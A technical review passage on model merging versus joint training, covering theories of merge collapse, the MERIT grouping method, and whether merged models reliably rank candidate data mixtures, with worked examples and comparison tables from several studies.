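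Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B experts to find out what predicts a collapse. They compared the losses with four measures of conflict between weight changes, including the share of parameters that two experts change in opposite directions and the cosine between their task vectors. None of the four correlated significantly with the loss for any merging method. The distance between the experts' hidden states (the values in the network's last layer when both process the same text) predicted the loss much better, with p = 0.001 for plain averaging.

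Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not rule out an effect from conflicts between weights. With 28 pairs, even a correlation of 0.35 would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The pairs also share the same eight experts, so they are not independent. A further test used the hidden-state measure to choose a replacement for the worst task in one group of Mistral experts. The largest loss fell from 71% to 18% or 19%, but a random replacement would probably have reduced it too.

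The paper explains collapse with rate-distortion theory, which studies how much accuracy must be lost when information is compressed. Here the experts are the information and the merged model is the compressed version. Let Δ be the largest distance between two experts' hidden states, taken as a root mean square over the inputs, and let d be the number of values in a hidden state. The distortion is the mean squared distance from the merged model's hidden states to those of the expert furthest from them. The theorem states that

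- every merged model has a distortion of at least Δ²/4, and
- some weighted average of the experts has a distortion of at most Δ²d/(2(d + 1)), which is close to Δ²/2 when d is large.

The paper's introduction wrongly presents the second value as a lower bound for any weighted average. The proven lower bound is Δ²/4, because no point can be closer than Δ/2 to both of two points that are Δ apart. This bound is not always achievable. With three experts whose hidden states are all Δ apart, the lowest possible distortion is Δ²/3.

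The theorem assumes linear mode connectivity, which it defines as an equally low training loss for every weighted average of the experts. If this held on every task, no merge would collapse on the training data. The proof of the upper limit also assumes that averaging the weights averages the hidden states, which does not follow from a low loss. This second assumption is closer to cross-task linearity.

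The lower limit needs neither assumption, but it applies to every model with the same kind of hidden layer. A jointly trained model must therefore also be at least Δ/2 from one of the two most distant experts, but it may still do both tasks well with different hidden states, so the limit cannot explain why merging would do worse than joint training. The experiments cannot explain this either, because they measure all losses relative to the experts. As in the one-layer theory of contradictory tasks, datasets whose experts merge badly may still share features that joint training can find.

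### What the base model already knows

*Will it Merge?* (2026) scored how well different fine-tuning updates survived merging, then compared the scores with properties of the weights and with the base model's existing knowledge of the subject. That existing knowledge correlated most strongly with successful merging. Updates that merged well also remained stable regardless of which other updates they were merged with.

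A simple explanation is that averaging dilutes each expert's changes. Suppose that outputs change in proportion to the weights, and that the base model scores a correct answer 1 point below a wrong one. Fine-tuning raises the correct answer by 8 points, which puts it 7 points ahead. If that expert is averaged with three others that have no effect on this question, the correct answer gains only 2 points and ends up 1 point ahead. If the base model knows less and starts 5 points behind, an expert that raises the correct answer by 12 points has the same 7-point lead, but the average gains only 3 points and still gives the wrong answer. The same reasoning would explain why merged models forget hard training images more often than easy ones.

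On this account, averaging should be a better substitute for joint training when fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities that the base model already has. Averaging should work less well when the datasets teach new facts or skills, because joint training can continue until the correct answer is the model's most likely output.

### Missing shared training

In each of these studies, the experts started from the same pre-trained model. Crisostomi notes that this helps keep their hidden units aligned. Merging usually does much worse without this shared starting point.

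*An Empirical Study of Multimodal Model Merging* (2023) compared merging separate weights with sharing one set from the start. It pre-trained a network with separate weights for different kinds of input, such as images and text, then merged these weights into one set and fine-tuned the result. On a test of matching images and captions, the merged network scored 71.4 on average, while a network that used the same weights for every kind of input from the start scored 78.1. On questions about images, the scores were 70.9 and 73.9. Fine-tuning after the merge probably recovered some of the performance lost in merging. When the study merged the weights after fine-tuning instead, merging lowered the matching score from 80.5 to 50.5.

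*On the Limits of Model Merging for Multilinguality in Pre-Training* (2026) reports that merging models each pre-trained on a single language led to collapse, while pre-training on a mix of languages worked.

However, a shared base model is not always enough for merging to match joint training. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct for translation and found that merged models did substantially worse than both a jointly fine-tuned model and the individually fine-tuned ones. Replacing the final layers of a merged model helped more than replacing other layers, which suggests that much of the damage was in the final layers, but even the best repaired model remained well behind. The study used a common training recipe for the joint model and did not search thoroughly for better settings, so tuning the joint model further would probably have widened the gap.

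### Merges that beat joint training

A merged model can also beat joint training, as some of the image classifiers in *Merge to Mix* did. *Expert Merging* (2025) learned separate merge coefficients for different parts of the network, using unlabelled data to make the merged model behave like its experts. With InternVL, a model for images and text, its best version scored 58.45 on average, compared with 57.66 for a model trained on the mixture and 56.59 for TIES. Although the merged and jointly trained models had similar averages, the merged model was about 8 to 12 points ahead on three of the benchmarks and 14 points behind on another. Learning the coefficients is a further stage of training, so the result is not evidence for plain averaging.

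The most notable result for a simple weighted average comes from MERIT, a method that Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, designed to replace joint training. It does not take the datasets as they come with one expert each, but decides which ones to train together. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of each dataset's loss at the base model, using up to 200 examples.
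2. Find the main directions along which the gradients disagree, using principal component analysis.
3. Split the datasets along one, two or three of these directions into two, four or eight groups of similar size, so that datasets with conflicting gradients tend to be in different groups.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on each group, and average the copies in proportion to their numbers of training tokens.

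Every dataset belongs to exactly one group, so the experts together use the same data as one joint run. Choi and Kim tested MERIT on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model for images and text, with 136 tasks. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 53.7 |
| Joint training, half an epoch | 52.7 |
| Joint training, one epoch | 54.3 |
| Joint training, two epochs | 54.7 |
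| Average of eight random groups | 54.5 |
| Average of two joint runs | 55.4 |
| MERIT, two groups | 55.2 |
| MERIT, four groups | 55.7 |
| MERIT, eight groups | 57.0 |

MERIT with eight groups beat one epoch of joint training in all five pairs of runs. Random groups gave only 54.5, so the choice of groups seems to matter more than merging itself.

Two of the eight benchmarks account for about four fifths of MERIT's 2.7-point advantage: TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, and LLaVA-Wild, which tests open-ended answers. On LLaVA-Wild, the base model scored 53.2, MERIT 52.0 and the joint model 41.9. Joint training had made the model's answers too short. For example, the joint model answered a question about the significance of a film scene with only the word "love". Much of MERIT's advantage thus came from preserving an ability the base model already had.

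### The local quadratic argument

Choi and Kim explain MERIT by assuming that all the experts lie in a region where the mixture loss L is approximately quadratic and convex. Let hℓ be the curvature of the loss along the direction uℓ. Then

Σ wi L(θi) − L(Σ wi θi) = ½ Σ hℓ Var(uℓᵀθi),

where Var is the weighted variance of the experts' positions along that direction. This is Jensen's inequality with the exact size of the gain. In the earlier one-parameter example, the experts are at 0 and 1, so the variance is ¼. The mixture loss has a curvature of 5, which gives a gain of ½ × 5 × ¼ = 0.625, exactly the amount by which the average beats the experts' mean loss.

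The experiment agrees with this part of the theory. With four groups, the experts had losses of 2.31, 1.99, 2.47 and 2.05, a mean of 2.20, and the merged model had a loss of 1.97. But this doesn't show that merging matches joint training, because the average in the one-parameter example also beats its experts' mean loss and is still much worse than the joint optimum.

The second part of the theory concerns the choice of groups. After one gradient step from the base model, the gain from averaging two equal groups is

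(η²/8)(ḡ1 − ḡ2)ᵀH(ḡ1 − ḡ2),

where η is the learning rate, H the curvature and ḡ1 and ḡ2 the groups' mean gradients. Placing conflicting datasets in different groups makes ḡ1 and ḡ2 more different and so increases the gain. Choi and Kim prove that their method gives the largest gain in a small example with four datasets. For larger numbers, they prove that it beats a random split on average if the conflicts are concentrated in a few directions.

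A merged model can have a larger gain over its experts' mean loss without being a better model. Suppose two datasets have loss ½(θ + 1)² and two have loss ½(θ − 1)², and each expert takes one gradient step on its mean loss from θ = 0, with a learning rate of 0.1. If each expert trains on two datasets with the same loss, one moves to −0.1 and the other to 0.1. Their mean loss on the mixture is 0.505, and their average is back at 0, where the loss is 0.5. If each expert instead trains on one dataset of each kind, neither moves, and their average is again at 0. The merged models are identical, but the gain is 0.005 for the first split and zero for the second, because the first split produces worse experts.

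The same is true of every equal split in the setting of the proofs, because one step of training followed by averaging gives the same weights as one joint step. The theory therefore does not explain why MERIT's groups did better than random ones. The explanation must involve something the one-step calculation leaves out, such as changes in the gradients during long runs.

The third part of the theory is implicit regularisation: averaging limits how far the model moves from the base model, even without an explicit penalty. The merged model's squared distance from the base model is never more than the experts' mean squared distance. In some theories of generalisation, a shorter distance gives a better guarantee on new data. This inequality again compares the merged model only with the experts, but Choi and Kim also measured the joint model's distance. After one epoch, the merged model with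 four groups was 7.5 units from the base model, and the joint model was 19.7. The merged model's training loss was 1.17, more than twice the joint model's 0.56.

MERIT therefore approximates joint training poorly in both weights and training loss, which is partly why it does better on the benchmarks. Staying closer to the base model cannot fully explain the improvement, because half an epoch of joint training moved the model less than a full epoch did but gave a worse score.

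### Whether the joint baseline was equally tuned

Choi and Kim tried several batch sizes for the joint model and reported the best, but used one fixed batch size for MERIT. They also tried three lengths of joint training. However, they do not report a search over learning rates with AdamW, the optimiser used in the main experiments. A lower learning rate, or a mixture with a larger share of open-ended examples, might have kept the joint model closer to the base model and preserved its longer answers.

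Choi and Kim also tried several versions of MERIT, with two, four or eight groups and two ways of comparing the gradients. The score of 57.0 comes from eight groups and cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' lengths. With eight groups and raw gradients, the score was 54.9, and LLaVA-Wild fell from 52.0 to 40.0. The large advantage over joint training therefore depends on exactly how the groups are formed.

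Choi and Kim varied the learning rate in a separate test with plain stochastic gradient descent. MERIT's best score was only 0.4 points higher than joint training's (53.8 against 53.4), although MERIT was still improving at the highest rate tested. Joint training did well at the high rates and badly at the low ones, yet Choi and Kim present the test as support for their argument that conflicts force joint training to use a low rate. Joint training's score of 17.7 at the lowest rate is also hard to reconcile with the base model's 53.7, because a very low rate should leave the model almost unchanged.

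The advantage was smaller in the other experiments. On a 7-billion-parameter model with 1.6 million examples, MERIT averaged 55.5 over three runs and joint training averaged 55.2. With a stronger base model, a single run gave 61.5 for MERIT and 60.9 for joint training, but joint training led by 1.6 points when LLaVA-Wild was excluded. On text-only tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, MERIT scored 58.4, against 57.6 for one epoch of joint training, 58.3 for two epochs, and 58.3 for averaging models trained on four random groups.

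A useful control would be to average the joint model's weights with the base model's and test the result on the same benchmarks. If the averaged model recovered the longer answers and kept the joint model's other gains, MERIT's advantage would come mostly from staying closer to the base model, and a developer could get the same advantage without splitting the data.

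## Why the same ranking can be enough without the same weights

A developer who uses merged models only to choose a data mixture needs them to show which candidate mixture is best. Whether they do depends on how their errors vary between mixtures. Correlation coefficients measure this variation only indirectly.

### From scores to a choice

The argument for choosing mixtures in this way has four premises:

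1. The merged models serve only to choose a mixture, so their own quality doesn't matter.
2. Choosing requires knowing which candidate is best, but not how good it is.
3. Any strictly increasing change of scores leaves the best candidate in place. Halving every score and adding 10 points, for example, changes the scores but not their order.
4. The merged models' scores are roughly a strictly increasing function of the jointly trained models' scores.

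Premises 1 to 3 are hard to dispute. Premise 4 is an empirical claim, and it is largely separate from how close the merged models' scores are to those of the jointly trained models. *Decouple Searching from Training* (Li and colleagues) compared several merging methods on 96 mixtures. Plain weighted averaging reached 84.5% of the jointly trained models' scores, with a rank correlation of 0.787. DELLA, a method that discards some of the weight changes, reached only 77.8% but ranked the mixtures almost equally well (0.784). Breadcrumbs, which also discards some changes, came closer to the jointly trained models' scores than DELLA did (83.1%) but ranked the mixtures less accurately (0.735).

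### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

**Proportional losses.** Tao and colleagues, in *Merge to Mix*, write their requirement as

L(merged model; T) ∝ L(jointly trained model; T)

for every subset of the datasets and every target task T. If the constant of proportionality is positive, the same subset has the lowest loss under both procedures. But their candidates include single datasets, for which the merged model and the jointly trained model are both simply the expert. The two losses are then equal, so the constant has to be 1 (unless the loss is zero), and the losses must be equal for every other subset too. Read literally, the condition demands identical performance, although Tao and colleagues say that their method needs much less than a close match.

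Tao and colleagues require only a positive correlation between merged and joint scores. They test this with Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the points on a graph of one score against the other follow a rising straight line. They argue that the best subset will be approximately the same under both procedures because multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change which subset minimizes it. This reasoning works if the losses are proportional, but if their correlation is below 1, the subset that ranks best under merging may not be the best under joint training.

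Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the scores, so it can be high even if the merged models' scores aren't linearly related to those of the jointly trained models. Suppose jointly trained models for five mixtures score 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, and the corresponding merged models score 50, 51, 52, 53 and 79. Pearson's coefficient is only 0.77, but Spearman's is 1, and choosing the mixture with the highest merged score gives the best jointly trained model. A Spearman coefficient below 1 means that at least one pair is out of order, and that pair may include the best mixture.

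**Exact order preservation.** Berasi and colleagues require that

f(merged 1) ≤ f(merged 2) whenever f(joint 1) ≤ f(joint 2),

where f is the performance measure. The best mixture then always has the highest merged score, but because the inequalities are weak, other mixtures may tie with it. If every merged model had the same score, the condition would hold and the choice would be arbitrary. Ties can easily occur on small benchmarks. VMC-Bench, one of the 14 that Berasi and colleagues use, has 1,000 questions, so accuracy changes in steps of 0.1 points. Their published algorithm settles ties by taking whichever mixture comes first in the list.

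| Condition | Can merged scores all be 10 points too low? | Does it guarantee the right choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional losses, positive constant | No, a fixed offset breaks proportionality | Yes |
| Positive Pearson correlation | Yes | No, unless it is exactly 1 |
| High Spearman correlation | Yes | No, unless it is exactly 1 |
| Exact order preservation | Yes | Yes, unless merged scores tie for first place |

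### A limit on selection regret

A more useful guarantee limits how much a wrong choice can cost. Let ji be the joint score of mixture i and mi its merged score, and suppose that

mi = ji + c + ei, with every error ei between −ε and ε.

The constant c is an offset shared by all the mixtures. Let b be the truly best mixture and s the one with the highest merged score. Since s won, ms ≥ mb. Substituting the formula for each score and cancelling c gives

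js + es ≥ jb + eb, so jb − js ≤ es − eb ≤ 2ε.

The left-hand side of the last line is the selection regret, so the regret is at most 2ε. This bound does not depend on c. If every merged model were between 29 and 31 points worse than its counterpart, the regret would still be at most 2 points. With the best choice of c, 2ε is the difference between the largest and smallest gaps.

If the best mixture leads all the others by more than 2ε, it must also have the highest merged score. Otherwise, its merged score is still within 2ε of the highest, so a developer can train on every mixture in that range and be sure of including the best one. If the merged scores are also compressed, so that mi = a·ji + c + ei with a between 0 and 1, the limit on regret becomes 2ε/a.

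The following invented scores show how a nearly perfect correlation can accompany a wrong choice.

| Mixture | Joint score | Merged score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| D | 79 | 82 | 3 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.999 and Spearman's is 0.9, but choosing by merged score still gives D instead of E, a regret of 1 point. The gaps range from 0 to 3 points, so the regret can be at most 3 points. Only D and E have merged scores within 3 points of the highest, so training a model on each would show that E is better.

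The correlation is high because A, B and C are so much worse than the rest. Between D and E alone, it is −1. Adding more bad mixtures to the candidates would raise the correlation further without improving the choice. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the rank correlation of one set of merged models fell from 0.81 over all mixtures to 0.59 among the best quarter.

Pooling results from different benchmarks can be just as misleading. Suppose three mixtures have joint scores of 80, 81 and 82 on an easy benchmark and 30, 31 and 32 on a hard one, and the merged models get the same scores in reverse order on each. Pearson's correlation over all six pairs of scores is 0.998, because it mostly reflects the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks. Tao and colleagues avoid this by calculating the correlation separately for each target task and then averaging.

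Even when the correlation is low, on the other hand, the chosen mixture may score almost as well as the best one. Suppose five mixtures have joint scores of 70.0, 70.1, 70.2, 70.3 and 70.4 and merged scores of 65.3, 65.0, 65.4, 65.1 and 65.2. Both correlations are −0.1, yet the regret is only 0.2 points, and even the worst choice would give a regret of only 0.4. Berasi and colleagues found a similar case with two datasets and a 2-billion-parameter model from the InternVL family. The median mixture averaged 66.1% over the benchmarks and the best averaged 66.2%, so a random choice would have scored within about 0.1 points of the best about half the time.

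### Why the order might survive merging

One reason to expect similar rankings is that, under plain gradient descent, merging and joint training change the model in the same way to first order. But this does not explain why merging would find the best blend of several datasets. To first order, the change in any smooth score is Σ wi ai, where ai is the change that dataset i would produce alone. This weighted average cannot exceed the largest ai, so a single dataset would always come first or tie for first.

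The best data proportions often combine several kinds of data. When Wang and colleagues mapped the scores of merged models over mixtures of four kinds of data, code performance was best close to pure code, but mathematics performance was best with a blend of mathematics, instruction and web data. A blended optimum like this depends on second-order effects. Some of these effects are the same for averaging and for training on the mixture, because both change the weights in the same way to first order and the score has the same curvature along that path, but others differ because the two sets of weights differ at second order.

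Another possible reason is a common offset. Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics and code in nine proportions, from 10% to 90%, and report a consistent offset between the merged and jointly trained models' scores, with closely aligned trends. A perfectly constant offset would give zero regret, but the theory does not predict one. For two datasets with shares w and 1 − w, the covariance formula for the second-order gap in weights reduces to

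joint − merged ≈ −[η²T(T−1)/2] w(1 − w)(H1 − H2)(g1 − g2).

The factor w(1 − w) is 0 for a single dataset, 0.09 for a 10/90 mixture, 0.21 for 30/70 and 0.25 for 50/50. The gap therefore varies little among balanced mixtures, but it is almost three times as large at 50/50 as at 10/90.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the offset arises because merging evens out random fluctuations in training. This benefit would vary with the shares. If the two experts have independent random errors of equal variance, a 50/50 average removes half of the variance, while a 10/90 average removes only 18%.

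They also argue that the merged models' smoother curves may be a more reliable guide than the fluctuating scores of real training runs. Smoothness is weak evidence of reliability, because the merged models are all averages of the same two experts, so neighbouring ones are bound to be similar. If one expert were unusually weak by chance, it would affect every merged model in proportion to its share. The curve would still be smooth, but it would tilt towards the other dataset.

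The offset changes most abruptly when the candidates include single datasets, as they do in *Merge to Mix*. Suppose training on dataset A alone gives a joint score of 50, training on A and B together gives 48, and merging adds 6 points. A alone gains nothing from merging, so the merged model for A and B is selected with a score of 54, for a regret of 2 points. A 6-point gain is realistic, since on the image tasks the merged models that Tao and colleagues selected scored 6.3 points higher on average than models trained on the same data. They excluded single datasets when computing correlations, to avoid inflating the results, but kept those datasets as candidates, so the correlations do not measure this error.

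A ranking can also hold when the gaps vary widely. In the two-dataset test by Li and colleagues, lengthening each run from 2 billion to 50 billion tokens reduced the merged models' mathematics scores from 104% to 79% of the jointly trained models' scores, but the four proportions stayed in the right order on mathematics at every length tested.

Their code results at 50 billion tokens were less orderly.

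| Share of mathematics | Joint code score | Merged code score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.98 | 33.19 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 33.10 | 25.50 | −7.60 |
| 60% | 30.66 | 20.97 | −9.69 |
| 80% | 27.44 | 14.31 | −13.13 |

Choosing the mixture by the merged models' scores gives 20% mathematics instead of 40%, a regret of 0.12 points. The upper bound on regret, 2ε, is 13.3 points, more than a hundred times larger. The bound is so loose here because it allows for errors that favour bad mixtures, while merging mostly made bad mixtures look worse. Merging lowered the scores of the worst mixtures most, which exaggerated the differences in score without moving those mixtures up the ranking.

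### The argument from equal curvature

Berasi and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that starts from the experts instead of the base model. They approximate the loss on each dataset by a quadratic around its own expert:

L(θ, Di) ≈ li + ½(θ − θi)ᵀHi(θ − θi),

where li is the expert's loss and Hi is the curvature there. No first-order term appears because they assume that the expert is at the minimum. Minimising the weighted sum of these losses gives the curvature-weighted average derived earlier for converged training, which reduces to the plain weighted average when the curvatures are equal.

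The argument assumes that every expert has reached the minimum of its loss, that each quadratic remains accurate as far as the joint optimum, and that the curvatures match. The experts may well not have reached their minima, since each trained for only 800 steps if each of the 102,400 training examples appeared once. *ACE-Merging* (2026) calls the curvature condition restrictive and states a stronger version, in which the curvature must be identical for all tasks and the same in every direction. The formula that Berasi and colleagues use doesn't require the curvature to be the same in every direction, since any shared curvature matrix cancels.

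If all the assumptions held, the merged and jointly trained models would have the same weights, which is a much closer match than Berasi and colleagues expect. If the curvatures were only nearly equal, the weights would be close and the errors in the scores would probably be small, so the regret, which is at most 2ε, would also be small. The argument does not explain why the ranking should stay the same when the curvatures differ greatly.

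The earlier one-parameter example shows that merging and joint training can rank mixtures in the same order even when they produce different model weights. The losses are θ²/2 and 9(θ − 1)²/2, so the experts are at 0 and 1. If the second dataset has share w, the merged model is at w and the joint optimum is at 9w/(1 + 8w). Both increase with w, so the two procedures rank all mixtures in the same order on any benchmark where a higher θ is always better.

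A benchmark that rewards a balance between the datasets gives a very different result. Suppose the score is 100 − 100(θ − 0.5)², which is highest at θ = 0.5.

| Share of dataset 2 | Merged θ | Merged score | Joint θ | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 84 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 96 | 0.79 | 91.3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 100 | 0.90 | 84 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 96 | 0.95 | 79.3 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 84 | 0.99 | 76.2 |

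The merged models perform best at a 50% share, but the best share for joint training is 10%. The rank correlation is 0 and the regret is 16 points. Unequal curvature is therefore a greater risk when the developer wants a good all-round model than when more of one dataset is always better.

In one of two checks of their assumptions, Berasi and colleagues moved the experts for general visual questions and for reading text in images along five random directions, up to twice the distance between the two experts. The loss on each expert's own data looked convex. This is fairly weak support, because in a space with millions of dimensions, the curvature along a random direction is close to the average over all directions, so a few sharp or downward-curving directions would barely affect the result. The direction towards the other expert matters most, as earlier results from Ren and colleagues suggest.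 The test also does not compare the two curvature matrices.

In their other check, they projected models trained on seven mixtures of the two datasets onto the plane that contains the base model and both experts. The projections fell close to the straight line between the experts, as linear merging would imply. However, a projection ignores any distance from the plane, so the models themselves may be far from the line. A model can also be on the line but at a different point from the merged model with the same weights. In the one-parameter example, every jointly trained model lies between the experts, but the 50% mixture is nine tenths of the way along.

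### Averages over benchmarks and longer training runs

Merged models can give the correct ranking of mixtures on every benchmark but the wrong ranking on average score. Suppose fine-tuning on mixture P gives scores of 60 on mathematics and 60 on code, while fine-tuning on mixture Q gives 50 and 74. Q has the better average, 62 against 60. If the merged models score 58 and 50 for P and 40 and 62 for Q, the ranking on each benchmark is still correct, but P now has the better average, 54 against 51. This happens because merging widened the gap on mathematics from 10 points to 18 and narrowed the gap on code from 14 to 12.

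Li and colleagues avoid this by averaging each mixture's ranks instead of its scores. If the order is right on every benchmark, the average ranks are right too. But ranks ignore the size of the differences, so the mixture with the best average rank may not have the best average score.

Developers also often use short expert runs to choose a mixture for a much longer run, so the ranking must hold across a change of scale as well as after merging. *RegMix* (2024), which predicts good mixtures from many small training runs, assumes that rankings stay the same across model sizes and amounts of data, and calls this the rank invariance hypothesis. It tested 64 mixtures on models with 1 million to 1 billion parameters and found high rank correlations in validation loss. But *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that the agreement depends on the learning rate. The correlation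 between small and larger models' rankings of data recipes was below 0.75 at standard rates and above 0.92 at rates below 10⁻⁴. When developers shortlisted only a few recipes, relying on small models trained at standard rates could raise the final validation loss by more than 0.25.

If merging introduces errors of up to ε1 and the change of scale introduces errors of up to ε2, the regret can be as large as 2(ε1 + ε2). Shortening the expert runs may reduce ε1 but increase ε2. In the work by Li and colleagues, merged models built from experts trained on 2 billion tokens scored, on average, within about 4% of equally short joint runs. But the ranking of these merged models had a correlation of only 0.55 with the ranking of 50-billion-token runs, compared with 0.81 when the experts were trained on 30 billion tokens.

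## Experiments that use merged models to choose data mixtures

Five groups of researchers have trained models on many candidate mixtures to test whether merged models can be used to find the good ones. In every study, the merged models' scores predicted the scores of the models trained on the mixtures better than chance, and the selected mixtures usually beat a random choice. However, they were often only slightly better than simpler choices, such as equal shares, and some were poor.

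### What the studies trained

The earliest of these tests was about data ablation, which means training on different subsets of the data to see what each one contributes. In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024), Na, Magnusson and colleagues started with a 130-million-parameter language model trained on 42 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. They divided a collection of scientific papers into 128 groups by field and year, added 11 groups of Wikipedia articles, and trained one expert per group on 1 billion tokens. They then compared the perplexity of averages of two or three experts with that of models trained on the same groups together. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better.

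In *Merge to Mix*, Tao and colleagues tested every subset of a small pool of datasets, merging models by plain averaging. For images, they took each of the eight tasks from the original task arithmetic experiments in turn as the target and trained CLIP ViT-B/32 for 10 epochs on each of the 127 subsets of the other seven. For language, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch on each of the 63 subsets of six datasets, then tested it on eight skills in Japanese and on general knowledge in English.

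The language models used IA3, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns multipliers for the keys and values in attention and the hidden units in the feed-forward layers. Multiplying a hidden unit's output by 1.2 has the same effect as multiplying the weights attached to that unit by 1.2, so averaging the experts' multipliers is equivalent to averaging their full weights. IA3 therefore avoids the cross terms that arise from averaging LoRA's two factors separately.

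Berasi and colleagues grouped 23 datasets into four domains: general questions about images, reading text in images, counting and perception, and charts. They used LoRA to fine-tune models from the Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5 families on 7 mixtures of two domains, 21 of three and 20 of four, and tested the resulting models on 14 benchmarks.

The other two studies concern mid-training, a late stage of pre-training in which developers use carefully chosen data to strengthen particular skills. For MergeMix, Wang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model (1.4 billion active per token) that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. They trained expert models on mathematics, code, instruction data and web text, and checked the merged models' predictions against full training runs on 12 mixtures.

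For their method, DeMix, Li and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and seven datasets: one general, three of mathematics and three of code. They trained 96 joint models on 50 billion tokens each. Half of every expert's training data was general text, so the experts had much more in common than experts trained on separate datasets.

### Agreement between merged and joint scores

| Study | Mixtures compared | Measure | Correlation |
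|---|---|---|---|
| Na and colleagues | 20 or 50 | Perplexity on outside text | Pearson, 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Tao and colleagues, images | 120 per target | Accuracy on the target | Pearson, 0.78 |
| Tao and colleagues, language | 57 per target | Score on the target | Pearson, 0.57 |
| Berasi and colleagues | 7, 21 or 20 | Average over 14 benchmarks | Spearman, 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 | Average over all benchmarks | Spearman, 0.92 |
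| Li and colleagues | 96 | General, code and mathematics scores | Spearman, 0.81 |

*Merge to Mix* and Berasi and colleagues both report the figures 0.57 and 0.78, by coincidence. They are mean Pearson coefficients for two kinds of task in *Merge to Mix*, and the lowest and highest Spearman coefficients from six comparisons in Berasi and colleagues' work.

Some of these coefficients are quite uncertain. The two-domain comparisons are weak evidence on their own because, with seven mixtures, a Spearman coefficient must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The four-domain comparisons used 20 mixtures, for which about 0.45 is enough, and gave 0.74 and 0.77. The MergeMix test used 12 mixtures, and a rough 95% interval for its coefficient of 0.92 is 0.73 to 0.98.

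Agreement also varied between skills. In the MergeMix test it was 0.98 for knowledge, 0.84 for mathematics, 0.80 for code and 0.72 for language understanding. Because the test used only 12 mixtures, the interval around 0.72 is wide, from about 0.25 to 0.92. The DeMix figure of 0.81 is the mean of 0.98 for mathematics, 0.81 for code and 0.64 for general benchmarks. Among the best quarter of the joint models, the correlation for general benchmarks was zero, so merged models were no help in choosing the best of the better mixtures for general ability.

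Na and colleagues found a case where merging was unnecessary. On held-out text from the groups in the mixture, the merged models' perplexity correlated with the joint models' perplexity at 0.77 to 0.95. Testing each expert only on text from its own group and averaging the scores gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. Merging predicted better on text from other sources, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for the mean of the experts' scores.

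### Scores of the selected mixtures

A developer cares more about the selected mixture's score than about the correlation. The table shows average test scores from *Merge to Mix*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best subset, which Tao and colleagues call the oracle, is the one whose joint model scored highest on validation data.

| Choice | Images | Language |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.482 | 0.340 |
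| Joint training on a random subset | 0.417 | 0.395 |
| Joint training on all datasets | 0.482 | 0.403 |
| Joint training on the subset selected by merging | 0.524 | 0.489 |
| Joint training on the best subset | 0.568 | 0.512 |
| The selected merged model itself | 0.587 | 0.491 |

The selection regret was therefore 4.4 points for images and 2.3 points for language. (The paper's averages for training on all datasets do not match its individual scores, which average 0.472 for images and 0.418 for language. The correction does not change the conclusion that selecting a subset was better.)

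Some choices were worse than the average suggests. For translation, the model trained jointly on the selected subset scored 0.176, slightly below the 0.179 expected from a random subset and well below the best subset's 0.216. The merged model for the same subset had scored 0.211. Merging evidently improved the score much more than joint training did for this subset, and the developer would not have known that without training on the subset.

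On Cars, a test of recognising car models, training on the selected subset reduced accuracy from 0.596 to 0.428. Every subset reduced accuracy on Cars and on three other image tasks (textures, satellite scenes and general scenes). The best choice for these four tasks was not to fine-tune, but the procedure did not include the untuned model among its candidates.

Comparing the merged models with the untuned model would have been easy and probably effective. On all four tasks, the selected merged model also scored below the untuned model, so the developer could have seen the problem before training. If the developer had kept the untuned model in those four cases and trained on the selected subset in the other four, the average would have been 0.581, higher than the 0.568 from always training on the best subset. This calculation uses test scores, whereas a developer would have to decide from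 validation scores.

The image results also make it unclear why a developer would train on the selected subset instead of using the merged model. The merged models averaged 0.587, higher than the joint models trained on even the best subsets. They also lost less of the base model's ability on the four tasks that fine-tuning harmed. Joint training on the selected subset did better only on the two digit-recognition tasks, MNIST (0.880 against 0.855) and SVHN (0.645 against 0.625).

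In the language experiments, merging may have contributed less than the average suggests. For six of the nine skills, the selected merged model and its joint counterpart have identical scores, probably because the selected subset contained a single dataset. Both models would then be the expert fine-tuned on that dataset. If so, testing the six experts without merging them would have found the same datasets.

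Part of the language gain also seems to come from learning the expected answer format. The untuned Llama model scored 0.055 on the English knowledge test, far below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The best subset raised this to 0.56. A difference that large is easy to detect in a merged model, so it provides little evidence about whether merging can distinguish between two good mixtures.

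### Average performance and individual skills

In Berasi and colleagues' experiments, the choice of mixture affected average performance much less. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of joint models trained on equal shares, the median candidate mixture, the mixture selected by merging and the best candidate mixture.

| Model and number of domains | Equal shares | Median | Selected | Best |
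|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, two | 64.1 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, three | 65.0 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, four | 65.2 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, four, full fine-tuning | 64.9 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, four | 72.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| InternVL3.5-2B, two | 66.2 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
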